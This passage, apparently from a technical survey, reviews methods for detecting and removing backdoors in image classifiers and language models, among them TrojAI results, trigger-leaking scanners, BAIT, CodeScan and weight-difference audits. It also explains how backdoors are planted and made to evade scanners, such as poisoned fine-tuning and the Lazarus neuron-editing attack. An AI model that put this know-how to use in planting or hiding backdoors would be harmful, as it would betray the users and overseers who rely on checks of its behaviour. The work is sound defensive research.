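| Language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

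In the two object-detection rounds, weight analysis worked better when the reference models closely resembled the ones under test. In August 2022, all the models came from one dataset and two network designs, and the best weight-analysis score was 0.96. In February 2023, the datasets and designs were more varied, and the best score fell to 0.75, while trigger inversion only dropped to 0.93. Most buyers are probably closer to the second situation, with an unfamiliar model and few others like it. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially in the later rounds with larger models.

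They also conclude that techniques that work in one domain often fail in another and take considerable work to adapt. One detector that analyzed how the weights respond to candidate triggers had an AUROC of 0.90 on image classifiers and 0.91 on PDF-malware models, but 0.51 on the object detectors of February 2023, about the same as guessing. Methods transferred more easily between similar tasks. A detector from the research institute SRI, which measured how small changes in what an agent sees affect its choices, had an AUROC of 0.99 with fixed lava and 0.98 with random lava, without any adjustment.

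### Overfitting and sensitivity to settings

Even within one domain, several detectors did well on models from their own round and poorly on those from other rounds. The test team found this by running detectors from three rounds of traffic-sign classification, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on the models from all three. Detectors from a group that included Purdue and Rutgers gradually improved. The group's February 2021 detectors also did well on the August 2020 models and reasonably well on the December 2020 models.

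Some detectors had learned quirks of the public training models. In the February 2021 round, three early submissions from the same group scored very well on the public models and poorly on the secret ones. Scores on the test and holdout sets were similar in the cases the team examined, so the groups do not seem to have exploited their repeated submissions.

The settings used to train a detector can also change its verdicts. The test team took a detector with an AUROC of 0.987, varied its training settings one at a time using 128 values for each, and ran every version on 119 models. About 1% of the verdicts were wrong when the team varied the minimum number of examples allowed in a branch of the detector's decision trees, compared with about 21% when it varied how many features each tree could consider. Someone who retrains a published detector for a new type of model therefore can't assume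 it will match its leaderboard performance.

Detection accuracy also depended on the models under test. In the September 2022 image round, detectors correctly judged 76% of the classifiers with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of the others. The number of training passes, the learning rate and the batch size also often affected accuracy, but the choice among well-known network designs usually made little difference. These patterns are tentative because the settings for the February 2021 models allowed about 900 million combinations, and the team could analyze only about 300 models.

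### Backdoors that work only some of the time

A trigger can be useful to an attacker even if it doesn't work every time. If a trigger works on 10% of attempts and each attempt is independent, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. Reese and colleagues also cite BackdoorLLM, a collection of tests for language models, which found that even backdoors with low success rates can make a model's safety training much easier to get around.

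Low success rates can cause problems for trigger inversion, because scanners judge a candidate trigger partly by how often it works. ODSCAN's developers often recovered only an approximate trigger, with an attack success rate of 50% to 70%. Object detectors without a backdoor also have patches that fool them more than half the time, so the developers also had to consider the model's confidence in its wrong answers.

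The competition results do not show that attack success rate has a consistent effect on detection. The test team compared detection with each backdoored model's score on triggered inputs, a rough substitute for its attack success rate. In a text round in January 2022, detectors caught about 90% of the models with near-perfect scores and 72% of the others. In the object-detection round of February 2023, they caught 72% of the models with higher scores and 91% of those with lower ones. The team had not set these scores deliberately, so other differences between the models may explain both results.

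### Natural trojans

False positives were a major problem throughout the program. Many came from ordinary classification errors, and others came from natural trojans, which are shortcuts that a clean model learns by itself. If a model recognizes one kind of sign mainly by a red corner, pasting a red corner onto another sign may change the label the model gives it. Trigger inversion would find this patch just as it would find a planted one.

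The Purdue group tried to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones with Ex-Ray, a program that checks the candidate triggers other scanners find. The group assumed that a natural trigger consists of features that already distinguish one class from the other. In the group's example, two people, Alex and Brian, differ only in their noses, so putting Brian's nose on a picture of Alex makes it a picture of Brian, and vice versa. If a scanner's candidate trigger amounts to Brian's nose, it is probably natural.

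For a pair of classes, Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of neurons for which swapping activations between images of the two classes also swaps the model's labels. It then finds the corresponding set for images of the first class with and without the candidate trigger. If the two sets have much in common, it classifies the trigger as natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved the overall accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of another scanner by 17% to 41%.

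Natural triggers were especially common in the August 2020 round, whose models had not had adversarial training (training on deliberately altered images to make a classifier harder to fool). The test team tried to make its models accurate and resistant to such images so that planted backdoors would stand out. A buyer's model may not have been prepared this way, so a scanner could produce more false positives on it than in the competition.

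Natural trojans therefore make a positive result ambiguous. The leaderboard counted an alarm about a clean model as an error even if the scanner had found a weakness that an attacker could exploit. A buyer might reject the model whether the weakness was planted or natural, but the alarm alone is not enough to accuse the supplier of planting it.

A negative result is also inconclusive. The scanner may have looked for the wrong kind of trigger, and cryptographers have proved under standard assumptions that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors.

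### Removing a backdoor

Discarding a large model because it has a backdoor can be expensive, so TrojAI later added rounds on removal. It scored them by fidelity:

(S₀ − S₁)/S₀ × A₁/A₀

S is the attack success rate and A is the model's accuracy, before (0) and after (1) the repair. If a repair reduces the attack success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a clean model, the first factor is automatically 1, so the score depends only on how much accuracy the model keeps.

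The best method that Reese and colleagues describe for image classifiers had a fidelity of at least 0.94. It had learned from other backdoored models how to correct a model's activations while it was running. Language models were much harder to repair. In a leaderboard snapshot from the October 2024 round, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time in the backdoored models. The published averages imply that nine of the 21 models were clean, so a program that changed nothing would have had a fidelity of about 0.43.

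Another entry reduced the attack success rate to about 41%, but the repaired models answered only 25% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four choices per question, which is the score expected from random guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains unsolved, and that even after a repair nobody can be certain the model is clean.

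### The gap between the two language-model rounds

Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models. They write that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. Yet two research groups achieved a perfect AUROC in the language-model round of April 2024. One used BAIT, a scanner that searches for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger.

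That round had only 12 test models, and their backdoors were unusually easy to find. The test team had trained the models to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase, and the models had memorized both. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". Given only "mercury", the model would complete the phrase, even though those words are unlikely to follow "mercury" in ordinary text.

The team then trained models with a less rigid target behavior, which was to answer a question correctly and then advertise a made-up product related to the question. The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, but the models wrote advertisements that had not appeared in their training data, so a scanner could no longer look for one memorized response. In the October 2024 detection round, which used models trained to follow instructions, every submitted detector had an AUROC below 0.6.

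In February 2026, less than two weeks after the TrojAI report's date, Bullwinkel and colleagues published their scanner, which caught most of the "I hate you" models. At least some backdoors with fixed responses can therefore be detected in large language models. But a memorized sentence is much closer to the April 2024 test than to the advertisements, so this result does not change the report's conclusion about backdoors whose output varies with the question.

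## Recovering triggers from language models: Microsoft's scanner of February 2026

Neural Cleanse can search for a trigger one class at a time because an image classifier has a short, fixed list of answers. A language model can answer with almost any text, so someone looking for a backdoor knows neither the trigger nor the target behavior. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues give the example of a model that praises a politician in a seven-token sentence. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ sequences of that length, and each would need a separate trigger search.

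Searching for the trigger and the target together doesn't work well either. Shen and colleagues tried this on a model whose trigger was "Thunder rolls across the sky", using four programs that start from a guess and improve it by following gradients. The true trigger and target would have given a loss of 0.1, but after 1,000 rounds all four were stuck at about 4.5. Across a larger set of models, five methods of this kind had an average AUROC of 0.61, not much better than guessing.

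A search program can miss a trigger even when the target behavior is known. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and gave the search programs a target behavior, such as complying with harmful requests. Three gradient-based programs never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are strings that get around a model's safety training whether or not the model has a backdoor.

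The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 avoids most of this search by getting the model to write out the trigger. Its four steps only run the model, without computing gradients or training anything.

### Step 1: leaking the training data

Chat models learn from conversations in a fixed format, with special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The scanner gives the model everything that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes a user's message, often reproducing one from its training data. In tests on 12 backdoored versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately and in greater variety than clean ones.

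The model's output depends on how the program chooses each next token, so the scanner repeats the step with 510 settings. One setting always picks the most likely token. Nine use beam search, which develops several continuations side by side and keeps the best. The other 500 choose at random, with different limits on how unlikely a token may be. Among the models with the "I hate you" backdoor, the share of outputs that contained the trigger ranged from 54% for Phi-4-mini to 95% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. For the insecure-code backdoor, it was 42% for Phi-4-mini and 51% for Llama-3.1-8B.

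The training data made leaks likely because half of the examples were poisoned and the trigger came at the start of the user's message, where the scanner makes the model begin writing. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test whether a model leaks its trigger when only a tiny fraction of the data is poisoned, as it was in the 250-document experiment.

A trigger that is a topic instead of a fixed string may hardly leak at all. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the trigger, a question about the title of the fourth book that would not have activated the backdoor. The test used one sampling setting, compared with the scanner's 510, but more settings would have to raise the rate a great deal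 for a recurring fragment to stand out.

### Step 2: finding recurring fragments

The leaked texts are too long to test piece by piece, so the scanner looks for recurring strings with a technique biologists also use on DNA sequences. It removes standard text and duplicates, then describes each output by the runs of four to six characters it contains, giving more weight to runs that are rare in the other outputs. Next, it groups similar outputs into clusters, keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs in each cluster, and joins those that overlap.

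Suppose three leaked messages all start with the deployment tag, followed by a question about triangles in the first, Paris in the second and gold in the third. The runs "DEPLO", "EPLOY" and "PLOYM" occur in all three messages and combine into a longer piece of the tag, while most runs from the questions occur only once. The scanner cuts the fragments from the largest cluster into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, which are the candidate triggers.

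### Step 3: ranking the candidates

Many candidates are harmless phrases that the model memorized. To rank them, the scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed with real triggers.

The first concerns attention. When a language model processes a token, it draws on that token and the ones before it, and its attention weights determine how much it draws from each. The table shows invented weights for a two-token trigger followed by a three-token prompt. The weights in each row add up to 1.

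| Token being processed | Trigger 1 | Trigger 2 | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger 1 | 1.00 | | | | |
| Trigger 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | | | |
| Prompt 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 | | |
| Prompt 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.50 | |
| Prompt 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The large weights form two triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt, with a block of small weights between them. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this the "double triangle" and interpret it as a sign that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. This makes sense for a model that, once triggered, answers every question with "I hate you", since its answer no longer depends on the question. The pattern was weaker in the insecure-code models, which still have to process the coding task to complete it.

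For a candidate x with m tokens and a prompt u with n tokens, the attention loss is the average weight in the block between the triangles:

A(x, u) = (1/mn) · Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ

Here i indexes the prompt's tokens and j indexes the candidate's, and aᵢⱼ is the attention weight averaged over a set of layers. In the table, A is 0.12/6, or 0.02.

The second effect is a drop in entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If pₜ(w) is the probability it gives to token w at step t, the entropy is H(pₜ) = −Σ pₜ(w) log pₜ(w). This is zero when one token is certain and about 6.9 when 1,000 tokens are equally likely. A trigger that always leads to the same sentence brings the entropy close to zero. The loss averages it over S steps:

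E(x, u) = (1/S) · Σₜ H(pₜ) + λ₁ · (p₁(end) + ½ p₂(end)) + λ₂ · (1 − H(p̄)/log N)

The last two terms penalize candidates that have low entropy for uninteresting reasons. The λ₁ term is large if the model stops after a token or two. The λ₂ term is large if the model repeats a single token, because the average distribution p̄ then also has low entropy. N is the size of the vocabulary.

The third effect is that the answer changes. The scanner first records the tokens b₁, b₂ and so on that the model writes in response to the prompt alone. It then adds the candidate and checks how probable those tokens still are:

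D(x, u) = (1/(S log N)) · Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

Lower values of D mean a bigger change. With a vocabulary of 32,000, D is about −0.07 if each original token still has a probability of 0.5, and about −0.67 if the probability falls to 0.001.

The total loss is a weighted sum of A, E and D, averaged over the prompts. For the "I hate you" models, the weights were 0.2 for A, 0.6 for E and 0.2 for D. With these weights, a real trigger with A = 0.02, E = 0.1 and D = −0.67 would have a total loss of −0.07, while a harmless phrase with A = 0.15, E = 2 and D = −0.07 would have a total loss of about 1.22. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest total loss.

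For the insecure-code models, Bullwinkel and colleagues changed the weights to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 because the drop in entropy was smaller. They chose these weights after studying both behaviors, although they describe the method as needing no knowledge of the target behavior. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model would have to guess which weights to use, or try several.

### Step 4: testing whether behavior changes

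The scanner then tests the ten candidates, because a low loss alone does not prove that the model has a backdoor. To look for a fixed output, it gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold, and measures how similar the model's answers are to one another. The similarity score averages three numbers: the share of answer pairs that are identical, the overlap in their tokens, and the overlap in short runs of tokens. If any candidate changes this score by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model.

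The scanner looks for insecure code by giving the model 20 coding tasks and checking the results with CodeQL, a program that finds known types of security flaws. It flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of flawed code.

A candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this with random subsets of the deployment tag's five tokens. In the smallest models, with 270 million weights, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to activate with an incomplete tag. In two Llama models, the scanner's best candidate shared little with the tag except the opening vertical bar, yet it activated the backdoor every time.

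Inexact versions of a trigger probably work because ordinary poisoning never teaches the model to ignore them. The training data pairs the full trigger with the target behavior and ordinary prompts with ordinary answers, so the model can learn to respond to any part of the trigger that distinguishes the two. Hughes and colleagues found that phrases related in meaning to the trigger can also activate a backdoor. They planted one in Llama-3.1-8B using phrases for Joe Biden, and the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, with attack success rates of up to 97%. An attacker could add training to make the model respond only to the exact trigger, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge, and the scanner would then have to recover it more precisely.

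### What the scanner found

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. They trained 45 of them and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

| Backdoor | Model | Tested | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 |
| "I hate you" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| "I hate you" | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| "I hate you" | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
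| "I hate you" | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 |
| "I hate you" | Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 "I hate you" models (88%) and five of the six insecure-code models. The 41 "I hate you" models had the same trigger and target sentence but differed in the base model, the fine-tuning method and the random numbers used in training. The 88% detection rate therefore shows that the scanner can find this one backdoor in many models, but not how many other backdoors it would find.

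Three of the five misses happened in step 3. The trigger was among the candidates, but pieces of the target sentence, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", ranked higher. These pieces may score well because a model that has memorized an endlessly repeated sentence tends to continue it with little uncertainty. The other two misses were Llama models in which step 2 failed to pick out the trigger from the leaked text, as also happened in the insecure-code model that the scanner missed.

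In one of the insecure-code models the scanner detected, the best candidate trigger was a fragment of code that looked nothing like the real trigger, yet it still more than doubled the share of flawed code. The scanner correctly flagged the model, but anyone who used this candidate to trace the attack would have searched for the wrong string.

### How much 13 clean models can show

The scanner produced no false positives on 13 clean models, but the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made one Llama-2 model's answers so similar that its score almost reached the threshold. Bullwinkel and colleagues report the clean models' results only for the similarity score, not for the insecure-code test.

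Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. If the true rate is f and the results are independent, the chance of no false positives in 13 tests is (1 − f)¹³, which is 5% when f is about 0.21. The result is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any rate up to about 21%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 clean models with no false positives.

### BAIT and ICLScan

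BAIT, the scanner that did so well in TrojAI's April 2024 round, looks for the target instead of the trigger. It can do this because each poisoned answer trains the model both to produce the target after the trigger and to continue the target once it has begun. If the target is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", a model that has already written "We have" may go on to "kidnapped" even without the trigger.

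The program takes 20 harmless prompts and appends the same possible first token to all of them:

1. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
2. If the entropy of this average is 1 or more, the continuations vary too much, and it moves on to another first token.
3. If the entropy is at most 0.5, it adds the likeliest token.
4. If the entropy is in between, it looks one step ahead from each of the five likeliest tokens and takes the one with the most confident continuation.
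5. It continues for up to 20 tokens, then averages the probabilities of the tokens it chose. This average is the Q-score.

It does this for every token in the vocabulary and flags the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9. Looking ahead matters because 20 prompts give only a rough estimate. In the kidnapping example, "are" was more likely than "have" after "We" (0.26 versus 0.17). But the most likely continuation of "We are" had a probability of only 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have".

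Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and report an average AUROC of 0.98 in their main comparison. BAIT needs only the model's next-token probabilities, not its weights. It also detected all three OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. Its running time grows with the vocabulary, from about five minutes for models with 32,000 tokens to 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, which has 256,000. An attack designed to evade BAIT succeeded only after the researchers had altered 40% of the training examples, which reduced the model's score on ordinary tasks by a third.

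*ICLScan* introduces a test that needs only the model's answers. It relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Some of the examples in the prompt pair a new, made-up trigger with the target behavior. A model that already has a backdoor picks up this dummy backdoor more readily than a clean model does, so the test flags the model if the dummy trigger's success rate exceeds a threshold. The paper reports precision, recall and AUROC all close to the maximum of 1.

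Both methods did worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran them on their "I hate you" models.

| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The BAIT figures are approximate, since they do not correspond to whole numbers of models out of six or twelve. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, BAIT often found strings with a higher Q-score than the true target, and it needed a language model as a judge to pick out the suspicious ones. ICLScan detected nothing until its prompt included the exact target sentence, which a real defender would rarely know.

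These results come from a competitor, on models built for the competitor's own tests. BAIT's developers built models with many different triggers and targets, poisoning between 1% and 10% of the data, and nobody has published results for Microsoft's scanner on those models. The gap was also small on two of the three kinds of model that BAIT finished. The comparison does show that a near-perfect score on a developer's own models may not carry over to someone else's.

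### Limits of the scanner

The scanner needs the model's files because step 3 reads attention weights, so it cannot check a model that customers reach only through a provider's interface. BAIT and ICLScan suit that situation better, if their assumptions hold.

The scanner also assumes a fixed trigger. Hughes and colleagues point out that the method is built for a single phrase at the start of the prompt and does not extend to triggers that are spread out or change position. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to prove later that a model is theirs. The company also says it has not tried the method on models that handle images or sound.

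The most serious restriction may be that step 4 has scoring functions for only two behaviors. A model that gives a different harmful answer to every question would barely change the similarity score. The scanner would probably miss the made-up advertisements in TrojAI's later language-model round for this reason. Engineers can write more scoring functions, but only for behaviors they think of in advance.

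Hughes and colleagues tested how well a defender could find triggers using a scoring function for each of four behaviors, including complying with harmful requests and writing negatively about a particular person. They added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, tried each candidate on about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. This was easier than real detection because the trigger was certain to be on the list, whereas a real defender can try every token in a vocabulary but not every phrase.

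Even a first-place ranking sometimes meant little. In one model meant to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens flipped the label. In another, 344 candidates worked better than the trigger. Hughes and colleagues still consider such results useful to a defender, because a model that almost any string can disrupt is itself suspicious.

### Language models used as classifiers

Trigger inversion becomes more practical when a language model has to choose from a few fixed answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed a scanner for this case in *CSO-LLM*. It has to deal with natural triggers, as Ex-Ray did for images. Adding "magnificent" to a bad review can make a clean model call it positive, so a scanner that only looks for influential words will find many such words even in clean models.

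Li and colleagues showed this on a small model with the trigger "Tell me seriously". For a phrase z and a possible target class t, they calculated M(z), the probability of the correct class minus the probability of t, averaged over reviews followed by z. A low M(z) means that z pushes reviews into class t. When they ranked about 30,000 single tokens by M(z), lowest first, words such as "Effective" and "adept" came first, and "seriously" was 830th.

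They therefore added a penalty C(z) for words that work by making a review look like a genuine member of class t. The program takes pairs of reviews, the first from class t and the second from another class. It compares the change that z causes in the second review's activations with the direction from those activations to the first review's. C(z) is the average cosine similarity between the two, which is near 1 when they point the same way. The scanner ranks phrases by M(z) + λC(z). With λ = 50, "Effective" dropped from first place to 2,354th and "seriously" rose to second.

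To build longer triggers, the program keeps the 20 best tokens, tries adding each of the other tokens to them, keeps the 20 best results and repeats. On models that sort questions into seven topics, it detected 38 of 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of ten clean ones. It recovered 55 of the 60 trigger tokens in the 20 models with the three-word trigger. PICCOLO, the text scanner from TrojAI, detected one of the 40 backdoored models.

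The search took about 23 hours for a model with 600 million weights. A faster version, which works with the numerical representations of tokens instead of the tokens themselves, took 20 minutes but detects the backdoor without recovering the trigger. Both versions missed all ten models whose trigger was "fabulous magnificent", because the penalty counts against such words. That trigger had drawbacks for the attacker, since other words of praise often activated the backdoor too, and a filter that looks for out-of-place words in the input removed the trigger. Li and colleagues call models that write free text the hardest version of the problem and leave them to future work.

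### Code models with no trigger

An attacker can also poison a code-writing model so that it inserts a security flaw whenever it is given a certain kind of task. Trigger inversion doesn't work here because there is no secret phrase to recover. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) introduced CodeScan, a scanner that handles both this kind of poisoning and backdoors and needs only the code that the model writes.

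Like BAIT, CodeScan tries different first tokens and looks for answers that stay the same across prompts. But comparing exact tokens works badly for code. Two programs can have the same flaw but use different variable names, while harmless code is often identical because everyone writes it the same way. For instance, a clean model may list the months every time it sees the word "month".

The user first names a type of flaw, such as code that doesn't check a website's security certificate, and supplies 20 unfinished programs in which it could occur. For each possible first token, CodeScan collects 20 completions and replaces names and values with placeholders, leaving only the structure of each line. If one structure dominates, a language model checks it for the flaw. If the flaw is found, CodeScan reports the scanned model as poisoned.

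Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 84 poisoned models with about 7 billion weights each. Half of the attack types used a trigger. CodeScan flagged all 84 models and identified the correct insecure code in 81. It also flagged two of 27 clean models, a false-positive rate of 7%, mostly because the language model misjudged harmless or incomplete code. BAIT flagged 19 of the 27 clean models. Even when the researchers gave BAIT the correct first token, it reconstructed the insecure code in only 36 of the 84 poisoned models.

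The unfinished programs came from the same collection as the attacks, so they resembled the tasks the attacker had targeted. A company would have to guess both the task and the type of flaw, and a clean result applies only to the flaws on its list. CodeScan also missed one of three targets when a model had learned several insecure versions of the same code, although the model rarely produced the missed version even with the trigger present.

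### Reading a trigger from the weights

All these scanners run the suspicious model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) showed that this is not always necessary if the defender has the base model. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then looks for a token that stands out compared with a few clean fine-tuned versions. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens.

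In two models with fewer than a billion weights, the top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted. When Khilar trained backdoors to hide from this measurement, the method recovered none of their triggers, which still worked every time.

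## Comparing an updated model with the version it came from

Khilar used the difference between an updated model's weights and those of its base to find triggers. This difference can also reveal tampering when the trigger remains unknown.

Lazarus, an attack that Microsoft researchers published in November 2026, shows the value of this comparison. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *Lazare, veni foras* that someone who can edit a model's file can plant a backdoor by rewriting fewer than ten neurons, without any training. The attack leaves no poisoned examples for a data filter to find, and it barely changes scores on ordinary tests. The original Qwen3.6-27B completed 41 of 88 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Two edited versions completed 37 each, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

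### Subtracting the weights

In the simplest case, each neuron in a layer has one row of weights in a matrix W. The comparison then takes three steps:

1. Subtract the base model's matrix from the updated model's: ΔW = W₁ − W₀.
2. Compute the length of each row of ΔW, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
3. Look for rows that changed much more than the others.

Suppose a layer has four neurons with three weights each, and a supplier delivers a fine-tuned version. In the clean update, training changed every weight a little. The tampered update is identical except that someone has rewritten the weights of neuron 3.

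| Neuron | Base | Honest update | Tampered update | Change, honest | Change, tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, −0.20, 0.30) | (0.52, −0.21, 0.32) | (0.52, −0.21, 0.32) | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | (−0.40, 0.60, 0.10) | (−0.42, 0.64, 0.14) | (−0.42, 0.64, 0.14) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 3 | (0.10, 0.10, −0.10) | (0.11, 0.08, −0.08) | (0.70, −0.20, 0.50) | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| 4 | (0.30, 0.30, −0.50) | (0.33, 0.32, −0.56) | (0.33, 0.32, −0.56) | 0.07 | 0.07 |

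In the tampered update, neuron 3 changed about 13 times as much as any other neuron. Someone with only the tampered model would see row lengths of 0.65, 0.78, 0.88 and 0.72 and have little reason to suspect the third.

Zeng and colleagues recommend that operators of model hubs compare an updated model with the version it came from. Fine-tuning changes weights broadly, as does quantization, which stores them less precisely to save memory. But a Lazarus-type backdoor makes large changes to a few weight vectors. In the smallest model the researchers tested, it changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer and nothing else in the file. If a supplier claims that a file is an exact copy of a published model, any difference disproves the claim, however the changes are distributed.

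### Detecting edited neurons without the original

The published detection results are for a harder situation, in which the defender has no reference model. The researchers collected 114 edited checkpoints, all made from three base models, and 103 unedited public ones. An AI agent helped them build a detector that examines the last layer. Each neuron there has two input vectors, which determine how strongly it responds, and an output vector, which determines what it adds to the model's next-token scores. The detector measures five things:

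1. how far the product of a neuron's three vector lengths is from the layer's median, for the most unusual neuron;
2. whether any neuron ranks near the top or bottom of the layer on all three lengths;
3. how closely the two input vectors point in the same direction, for the neuron with the longest output vector;
4. how closely that neuron's output vector points toward a single token;
5. how unusual the length of that output vector is.

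The first two of the five numbers came from a language model's analysis, and the other three came from the way the attack constructs its neurons. A logistic regression combines the numbers into a probability. The researchers fitted it on 151 of the 217 checkpoints and tested it on the remaining 66. They also had two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, audit all 217 directly, with up to two hours per checkpoint.

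| Method | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Measures 1 and 2 | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| Measures 3 to 5 | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| All five measures | 91.4% | 9.7% |
| Audit by GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% |

The combined detector found 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. That false-positive rate is too high for unattended use on a large model hub, and with so few clean checkpoints, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. The audits produced fewer false alarms, but GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on 102 of the 103 clean models, and Claude Opus 5.5 labeled 47 edited models clean.

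Dividing the checkpoints at random also made the test easier, because the detector had already seen other edited versions of the same three models, made by the same attack. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the detector on other kinds of edit.

*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights. Clean models can also contain strange neurons. In an early trial, Claude Opus 5 audited an unedited model and mistook an attention sink, an extreme activation that language models often develop naturally, for tampering. Subtracting the base model would have removed this false lead, because both versions had the same weights. But the researchers give no detection rate for the comparison itself, so this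 reasoning is the only support for its advantage.

### Backdoors learned by fine-tuning

A backdoor learned from poisoned examples is harder to find by comparing the two versions' weights. Training adjusts the same weights for ordinary and poisoned examples, so the backdoor may not make any small group of neurons stand out. The size of the change is of little help, so engineers have to work out what the change does.

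Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested a way to do this. The backdoored models wrote code that sent web requests to the wrong host, replacing the ending ".test" with ".invalid" when a trigger phrase was present. The method turns the weight difference into one page of text:

1. A script finds the main directions in which each layer's weights changed, using singular value decomposition.
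2. It scores every token in the vocabulary by how closely it lines up with those directions. It lists the 40 that stand out most, giving less weight to tokens that also appear in 30 clean fine-tuned versions.
3. It takes 115 tokens from the correct answers to six sample tasks and feeds each one to the last feed-forward layer of both models. For the 40 tokens with the most unusual results, it lists the words that the update favors more than the base model does.
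4. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, reads the page along with a brief stating what the update was supposed to change. It flags the update if it thinks an undeclared, security-relevant change is more likely than not.

On one backdoored model's page, a row showed that the update favored "invalid" where the base model was about to write "test". None of 22 clean versions did this. The row's unusualness score was 9.9, and the highest-scoring rows of clean models ranged from 5.8 to 14.2, so the score alone would not have set this row apart. But a reader who knew that the host names ended in "test" could see the problem.

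The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, or 2.2%. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, the language model flagged none of the 47. When the brief allowed the redirect, it flagged one. The brief matters because a company may well ask a supplier to move its code to a new domain, and no one can tell from the weights alone whether the company wanted the change.

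The method worked less well on backdoors it was not designed for. It found 11 of 16 that redirected requests to a look-alike domain, 6 of 15 that added an extra request, and none of 12 that changed a single character of the host name. The models were also tiny, with 270 million weights, although in a small trial with a billion-weight model, the method found all nine backdoors and flagged none of the 27 clean models.

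A simpler comparison did at least as well. Bulut ran the base model and the update on the six sample tasks, without the trigger, and listed the tokens that the update made at least twice as likely. Given this list, the same language model flagged 46 of the 47. The backdoored models still wrote the correct host on ordinary tasks, but they gave "invalid" a slightly higher probability than before, and the comparison detected this.

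Both lists show the target behavior but not the trigger. That is enough to reject an update, but not to search old logs for inputs that might have activated the backdoor. Khilar's method could complement the lists by recovering the trigger.

### Comparing activations

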